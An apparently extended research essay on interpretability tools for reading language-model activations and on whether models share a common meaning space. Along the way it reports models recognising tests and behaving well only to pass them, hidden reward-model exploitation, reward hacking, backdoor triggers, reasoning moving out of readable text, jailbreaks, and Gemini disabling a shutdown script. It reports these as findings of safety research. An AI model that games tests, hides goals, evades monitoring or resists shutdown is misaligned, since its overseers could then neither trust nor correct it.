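Descriptions like these have already helped with real problems. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

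They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had noticed it was taking a test. They read the descriptions at 50 randomly chosen positions in each response and flagged the response if any description suggested that the model had noticed. On 10 of 16 tests, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those 10 the model never openly mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

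Nobody can observe directly whether the model has noticed that it is being tested. But the descriptions revealed test awareness more often when the researchers steered the model toward it, and less often or equally often when they made the prompts more realistic. The descriptions also missed some clear cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they revealed awareness less often than the model's own statements did, partly because they covered only 50 positions and could easily miss the relevant passage.

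In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that hid what researchers had trained it to do, which was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The agents found the root cause more often with natural language autoencoders than without them, even when they had no access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

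This is useful for auditing, but it is weaker evidence about what the activations contain. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model being investigated, which had learned about the supposed flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Some descriptions named that study, but the verbalizer could have recalled it from its own memory, with the activation providing only a hint.

The verbalizers also produce false claims, such as that a text about Korean royal history mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle that didn't appear in it. Most false claims were related to the text, and broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that came up at several positions were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which is surprising because removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction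 more than removing a false one.

Vague words cause a different problem because they can make a verbalizer look more accurate than it is. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether verbalizers could identify what further training had changed in a model. Each altered model had its own target word. For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for which it was the wrong answer, which may partly explain why it seemed especially easy to find.

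### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles also produce text from activations, but they answer questions that a person chooses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples of three kinds. In each example, the oracle received activations but not the text that produced them, and had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, make yes-or-no judgments about a text, or predict the words just before or after the activations.

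One of their tests used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with encoded hidden instructions, the gap was smaller, 59% to 52%.

An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that asking four oracles how confident they were gave no useful information. Drawing twenty answers and checking how many agreed worked much better. When people could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

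The question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" may be only a plausible guess. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence. If either method fails to mention a concept, the model may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for example, studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

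*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave an oracle and an autoencoder the same activations and found that their texts shared only a minority of their concepts. That is less agreement than we might expect if both methods simply read off what an activation contains. Both texts could still be right, since an activation may well contain more than either could mention. But two people who read the same model with different tools could get quite different impressions of it.

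### Writing examples instead of descriptions

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, avoid descriptions altogether. They train a copy of the model to write a text that strongly activates a given direction v. To score a text x, they run it through the original model and take the best match at any position t:

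score = the highest value of cos( v, h_t(x) )

Anyone with the model can check this score, whereas a description needs a person or another model to judge it. The method also worked better than searching existing text. In matching the activation at the end of an unfamiliar passage, a single attempt reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 after subtracting the average activation, compared with 0.60 for the best match among 10 million tokens of web text.

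The researchers then used steering vectors whose concepts they knew. Another AI model read the output of each method and had to pick the right concept from ten candidates:

| Method | Concepts in text | Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The differences between the top two methods aren't statistically significant. A rough idea of the concept is often enough to pick it from ten candidates, so these figures don't mean that the methods would find the exact concept without the list.

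Examples have an advantage for concepts without names. A verbalizer given the direction for the pattern in disclaimers, apologies and recipes would have to describe that pattern in words. Activation inversion could generate a disclaimer, an apology and the end of a recipe, and a person would work out what they have in common. But the disjunction problem returns if, for instance, every example is about a dog on a beach. The score shows that the text activates the direction, but not whether the dog or the beach is responsible. People would have to change one detail at a time to find out.

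The method also fails for some kinds of content. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small changes to a model so that a trigger in the prompt would set off an unusual response. 69% of the generated texts named the trigger when it was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", but none did when it was a three-digit number.

### Whether a model can read only itself

Nearly all of these methods use parts of the model they read or start from a copy of it. The Jacobian lens uses the model's later layers and token table. Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and inversion models all start as copies of the model. A copy already uses the model's coordinates, so researchers don't have to find a rotation to align the two. These methods could work just as well if every model arranged meanings in a completely different way. Their success supports a link between one model's states and human words,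 but it isn't evidence that different models share a space.

A copy might be able to describe activations without reading them closely. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether descriptions reflect the target's internal states or the describer's own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as one person's favorite food and board game. They then gave each model only a name and passed its activations to an oracle that had never learned these facts. For the models with public weights, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. The oracles couldn't have remembered the answers, so they seem to have read a little new information from the activations. Some of the gain, though, could come from better guesses about what people commonly like.

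To learn about a shared space, we need readers that work on models other than the one they were built for. Without special training, they do this poorly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that reading across models mostly failed with one trained method and gave inconsistent results with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt and needs no training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders seem to transfer between versions of the same model, but such versions probably still have nearly the same coordinates.

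*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gets better results by training an adapter, a network that converts another model's activations into inputs that the reader can use. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could then answer questions about texts that Llama, Gemma and Yi models had processed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answers had these average similarities in meaning to the correct ones, where higher is better:

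| Reader of Llama's activations | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama, with an adapter | 0.379 |
| Qwen, with an adapter and further training for Llama | 0.369 |
| Llama, as an activation oracle | 0.362 |
| Qwen, trained to read itself, with only a new adapter for Llama | 0.346 |
| Llama, with Patchscopes | -0.147 |

A foreign reader is thus nearly as good as a native one, at least for passages of up to 64 tokens. Without the activations, the trained reader could still answer some questions about the general kind of text, but it did much worse on specific facts.

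The fourth row is the most relevant to a shared space. Qwen had learned to answer questions about its own activations, and it needed only a new adapter to answer questions about Llama's. However, the standard adapter isn't limited to linear maps, and it has about 241 million adjustable numbers, far more than the rotation that Cheng and colleagues used. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each model and layer, using hundreds of thousands of texts. Developers also use adapters of this kind to connect image models to language models. An adapter this flexible could succeed even if the two models arranged their information quite differently.

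A stricter experiment would fit a rotation from Llama's activations to Qwen's, then pass the rotated vectors to a verbalizer trained only on Qwen, without retraining it. If its descriptions were about as accurate as they are for Qwen, the same labels would work for both models, and a shared space would have let us read Llama without training a new verbalizer. If the descriptions were accurate for countries and animals but not for less familiar features, we would know which labels have to be worked out again for each model.

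## Whether such a map would make interpretability tractable

A verbalizer that could read every model would save researchers work, but people who want to understand a model usually have a particular question, such as whether it is about to cheat on a task. To get from a shared map of meanings to answers of that kind, we need four premises:

1. The map covers what matters in an activation.
2. The map is faithful, meaning that its labels are true of the model.
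3. Knowing what a model represents tells us what it will do.
4. The map keeps working as models change.

Each premise can be partly true, and a map that fails for some questions may still work for others.

### How much of an activation the map would cover

A map could leave out most of an activation and still cover the important part. Gurnee and colleagues found that the word directions they could read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, yet removing the strongest ones almost eliminated two-step reasoning. Longer texts can express more than single words. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used activation inversion to generate texts that activated 89% of the autoencoder features they had held out, so there seem to be few features that no text can activate.

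However, it is hard to tell how much the uncovered part matters. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The increase in loss looks small because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power. If the loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing power, a reconstruction that raises the loss from 1.8 to 2.0 undoes a tenfold increase. Bushnaq also noted that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. These figures are from 2024, but natural language autoencoders have the same problem, because nobody knows what is in the 20% to 40% of the variance that their descriptions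 don't explain.

A rough count shows how much a description has to leave out. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can contain at most

500 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 7,800 bits

or about 12% as much, and readable English contains far less than that. Much of the vector is probably noise or repetition, so the text may not lose 88% of anything useful. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that some loss is unavoidable, because models compute with vectors and translate to and from language only at the two ends.

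Some states may also have no short description. tsogt's *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* describes a party game in which players have to make a partner guess a secret word, using only 33 permitted words. "Salt" and "sun" are easy, but "tort law" is much harder. English has many more words, but we could still describe the pattern shared by legal disclaimers, airline apologies and the last lines of recipes only by listing where it occurs. People could coin a word for this pattern, but it would help only if a few examples were enough for them to predict where else the pattern occurs.

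### Whether the labels are true

The best reason to trust labels like these is that researchers have tested some of them by changing the model. A single swap of "France" for "China" inside Claude changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap would be unlikely to have this effect if the labels were only plausible guesses from the context.

Most labels never get such a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and their verbalizers do fabricate details. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that a verbalizer can fabricate the thoughts someone is trying to monitor. Interventions can also be inconclusive. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by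 Neel Nanda's team, lists self-repair among the obstacles. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so an intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove the label wrong.

A label can also be true but uninformative. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests checking whether we learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. By this standard, some findings are less impressive than they sound. For example, natural language autoencoders can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation, but a careful person could often infer the same from the conversation. Knowing that the model has made the inference is still useful.

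A shared space could make labels easier to check. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the verbalizer might have remembered the fictitious Oxford study instead of reading it from the activation. A verbalizer built from another company's model would not have learned about the study, so if it mentioned the study, the information would have to come from the activation. This check works only if the map between the models is simple, because a flexible adapter trained on enough data could learn to supply the answer itself.

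### From what a model represents to what it does

Some of the most useful results in interpretability come from reading or changing a single thing that a model represents. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. Steering can have side effects, so some of the increase might not come from the loss of awareness. But without the intervention, Anthropic might have taken the 0% rate as evidence that the model would also behave well outside tests.

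Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal and can monitor models in real time. This is good evidence that a model's internal states contain information about what it is doing, including behavior its developers want to prevent.

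Neither result required a map of meanings, though. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked at least as well as the autoencoders that researchers had spent years developing. Probes usually need only labeled examples. Nanda's team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. A map of meanings would probably also be most useful for discovery.

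A more basic objection is that the content of a state isn't the computation that uses it. Suppose two chatbots represent whether the user is a doctor and whether a question concerns a dangerous dose of a drug:

| The user and the question | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| a doctor, a dangerous dose | answers | refuses |
| a doctor, a safe dose | answers | answers |
| not a doctor, a dangerous dose | refuses | refuses |
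| not a doctor, a safe dose | answers | answers |

The two chatbots could have identical activations at a given layer for every question. A perfect map would then label those activations identically, even though the chatbots treat doctors differently. The difference would be in the weights of later layers.

We can also read the later layers, where "refuse" would show up in one chatbot and not in the other, much as "spider" showed up in Claude before "8". Reading this sequence of contents tells us a lot about how the model reached an answer, but only for the prompts we have tried. If we never ask, as a doctor, about a dangerous dose, we won't learn that the chatbots differ, whereas someone who understood the weights could predict it.

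The connections between parts of a network matter as well as their labels. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) found that what a feature connects to in later layers predicts whether it can steer the model. But there isn't yet an agreed way to divide a network's computation into parts. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field needs a clearer idea of what computation in a neural network consists of, and that defining a "circuit" is the hard part of the problem. A map of meanings doesn't help with this, because it labels the network's states without explaining the steps between them.

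### Whether the map survives further training

Developers keep training language models after the models have learned to predict text, so a map would have to stay accurate through that further training. Some evidence suggests it could. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of further-trained models, including some with hidden triggers for bad behavior, with those of the original versions. They found that the further training reused functions the neurons already had. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If that is right, a map made before the "forgetting" might still locate the hidden knowledge.

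Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score, is the most serious worry. A model trained this way no longer has to match human text and can use whatever internal states earn a high score. The identifiability theorems are little help because they cover models that make the same predictions, and there is no reason to expect that of models from two companies that reward different behavior.

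Models learn many of their concepts from human text before reinforcement learning, which may mostly change how they combine those concepts. Shone and Dunlap's results fit this, but we can't infer from their small-scale examples what happens after very long reinforcement learning.

There is more evidence of a related change, in which models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) explains that current models solve hard problems by writing notes in ordinary language and rereading them, which happens to let people and more trusted models read them too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without such notes, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't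 show that the models' concepts have drifted from human ones, since a model could do arithmetic silently with ordinary concepts of number. But if more of the reasoning happens inside the network, a map of its states becomes more valuable and harder to check against what the model writes.

Future systems could also differ from today's language models in more basic ways. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies in an appendix that this objection would count against nearly all experimental safety research, and that the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current models if they arrive soon. These are reasons to keep studying current models, but they don't show that a particular map would carry over to future systems.

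Refitting a rotation to a new model would be easy, since researchers would only need to run the same texts through both models. But they would fit it to things both models represent, so a good fit wouldn't show that the rotation also works for things only the new model has learned.

### Natural abstractions and concepts that people lack

A much more capable model might also have concepts that no person has. The main reason to expect otherwise is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth (the user johnswentworth, who considered the vec2vec result probably irrelevant in practice) divided into three claims in 2021. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary much simpler than the system. A car contains an enormous number of atoms, for instance, but affects a traffic jam a mile away through little more than its position and speed. The second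 claim is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and the third is that many kinds of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden quantity Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

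The first condition means that once we know Λ, seeing one part doesn't help us predict the other. The second means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of a thousand tosses. If we know the coin's bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. We can also estimate the bias from either batch, usually to within about 1.5 percentage points, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

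Suppose a person uses Λ and a machine uses another quantity, M, that also meets both conditions. Either batch alone is enough to work out M. But the two batches are independent given Λ, so they can't both contain the same information beyond Λ. Λ must therefore determine M. By the same argument with the roles swapped, M determines Λ, so a translation between the two exists.

This is a reason to expect that minds can understand each other's concepts, and unlike the identifiability theorems, it isn't limited to one kind of network. But it assumes that the person and the machine agree on the probabilities of what they observe and that their concepts satisfy both conditions. It also doesn't guarantee a simple translation, such as a rotation, or identify where M is in a network.

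In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems available then didn't establish the hypothesis's main claims, that some of those claims lacked a precise formulation, and that there had been too few experiments. The later theorem about natural latents answers part of these objections by proving that some quantities are translatable, but it doesn't show that human concepts such as "justice", or the directions in a language model, are among them.

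The coin also shows how a model could have natural concepts that people lack. With ten tosses per batch, the typical error in the estimate is about 15 percentage points, too large to tell a 55% coin from a 60% coin. With ten thousand, the error is half a point and the difference is obvious. Similarly, a model that has processed trillions of words could detect patterns in text that are too weak for a person to notice. Two such models could agree on a concept that is natural given that much data, even though no person has read enough to form it.

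People might still be able to learn the concept, as they learn unfamiliar concepts in physics or law. That could take a lot of preparation, since a short definition of "derivative" doesn't help someone much if they have never seen a graph. Other AI models could also do the reading. tsogt argues that the Platonic hypothesis is right and that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. But the published tests of reading across models mostly use passages about ordinary subjects, so they can't show whether a weaker model would understand a concept that only the stronger one has.

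### The uses proposed on the forum

The confident reply of 2025 suggested that a shared space might, among other things, let researchers study a feature or circuit in one model and then look for its counterpart in others. To do this for a single direction, researchers have to fit a map to paired texts and test whether the translated direction does the same thing in the second model. This has partly worked for steering vectors and for a probe that detects false answers.

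Translating findings between models may save little work. If a pair of prompts is enough to find a steering vector, repeating the work in the second model is easier than translating the result. Translation would help more with findings that are hard to obtain, such as a direction from a model that researchers deliberately trained to hide a goal. They could rotate that direction into an ordinary model, where they have no examples of the behavior, and see whether anything activates it. Circuits are harder to carry over because they are made of weights. A rotation can indicate where a circuit's inputs and outputs should be in the second model, but not whether that model computes the outputs from the inputs in the same way.

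The reply also expressed hope that a shared space would explain why jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, often work on several models. If a direction for refusing requests has a counterpart in each model, a prompt that suppresses it in one might suppress it in the others. To show this, researchers would have to measure the refusal direction in models where the same jailbreak succeeds and in models where it fails. Similar safety training could also explain why jailbreaks work on several models, even without a universal space.

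The proposal to extend the logit lens has worked quite well, but without a second model. The Jacobian lens gets its map from the network's own later layers. The J++ lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey described also adopts a change from the R-lens, a variant designed to make readings of early layers more faithful. This did not require the universal space, because a model already has a table of token vectors to translate into.

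The most original proposal compares two round trips. Researchers would translate an activation u from model A into model B and back, then compare the result with a trip from A into the shared space and back. With T for the translation into B, S for the translation back and R for the trip through the shared space, the two errors are

| S(T(u)) - u | and | R(u) - u |

If the first error is large and the second is small, A supposedly has a concept that B lacks. No published study seems to have made this exact comparison between two language models' activations. vec2vec computes both kinds of error during training, but only to minimize them, and only for text embeddings.

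The comparison could easily fail to detect a missing concept. If T is a rotation and S is its inverse, every vector returns exactly to where it started, even if model B contains only random numbers. A round trip can therefore be perfect whatever concepts B has or lacks.

A flexible translator can do something similar even if it isn't a rotation. Suppose A represents a passage as (3, 2), where the first number stands for "dog" and the second for the pattern in disclaimers and recipes, which B lacks. The translator could send the passage to (3, 0.002) in B and multiply the second number by 1,000 on the way back. The round trip would have zero error, although 0.002 is too small to affect B. This worry is realistic because researchers found in 2017 that CycleGAN, the image method that inspired much of vec2vec, did something like it. When it turned aerial photos into maps, it stored details of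 the photos in nearly invisible patterns, then used those patterns to restore the photos.

Researchers could add a little noise to the vector while it is in B. Noise of 0.01 would barely affect B, but it becomes an error of 10 when the vector is translated back, which exposes the trick. A better test would be to run B on the translated vector and check whether B's output depends on the concept.

A large error can also mislead, because it may only mean that the translator wasn't trained on the subject. vec2vec's translators did badly on medical records even where the two models' raw vectors matched well. Conversely, if a concept accounts for only 0.1% of the variation in an activation, losing it entirely adds at most 0.1% of that variation to the average error, which ordinary inaccuracies would hide. Researchers could test the method's accuracy by training one of two identical models on a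 fictional fact and checking whether the round trip detects it.

Crosscoders already serve the same purpose more directly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' activations at once, and it separates the features both models have from those only one has. It can produce similar errors, because the penalty that keeps most features inactive can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

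### Where interpretability researchers stand

The two best-known teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Anthropic's team long hoped to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had substantially shifted its priorities toward work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

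This gives some support to the idea that we can map internal states onto human words, and one person in the forum thread expected the biggest benefits to be in monitoring. But the methods Anthropic has published interpret a model using its own weights or a copy of the model, so they don't depend on a universal space.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. The team had hoped that autoencoders would provide an interpretable form of any activation, which is very close to the hope for a shared space in the forum reply. After working on them for much of 2024, the team decided that they weren't useful enough to justify so much effort. For example, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task, trying simple methods first and developing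 new ones only if those fail.

Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to examine its activations, but this approach depends on written reasoning that people can still trust.

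Critics think such pragmatism has a drawback. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, if researchers judge interpretability only by whether it beats simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever improves a score rather than whatever leads to understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* looks for a position between the two camps, agreeing with the pragmatists that research must start from models' actual behavior and data.

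### Reading neurons directly

Other researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks in detail, for reasons unrelated to a universal space. They study individual neurons, the units inside each MLP. Many researchers had given up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

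Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) argues that this was mostly a misreading. A neuron's jobs often turn out to be related once we see how they developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

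Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from how "one job" is defined. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general. If people can explain any odd combination as a natural offshoot, too many neurons will seem to have one job, so it matters whether the description of a neuron predicts anything.

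In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer Qwen model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

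Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They take this as a sign that only the strong activations need explaining. Bushnaq's point about small increases applies here too. If the loss fell by 10% for every tenfold increase in computing power, a 2.9% rise would be like training the model with about half the computing power. The weak activations may therefore matter more than they seem to. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really do have several unrelated functions.

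Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and one of the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the evangelist is named John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

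This approach deals with content and computation together, because a neuron has both a condition that activates it and an effect. It still relies on human language. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find which words a neuron promotes, so they needed a map from one model's states to words.

testingthewaters asks whether the neuron descriptions would also hold for nonsense text, for jailbreaks and for prompts with new patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. Explanations of familiar text are less valuable, since people can often predict what a model will do with it anyway.

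In Shone and Dunlap's practical tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training. If AI agents can label the neurons of each new model cheaply, a universal map that carries labels from one model to the next would save much less work than seemed likely in 2025.
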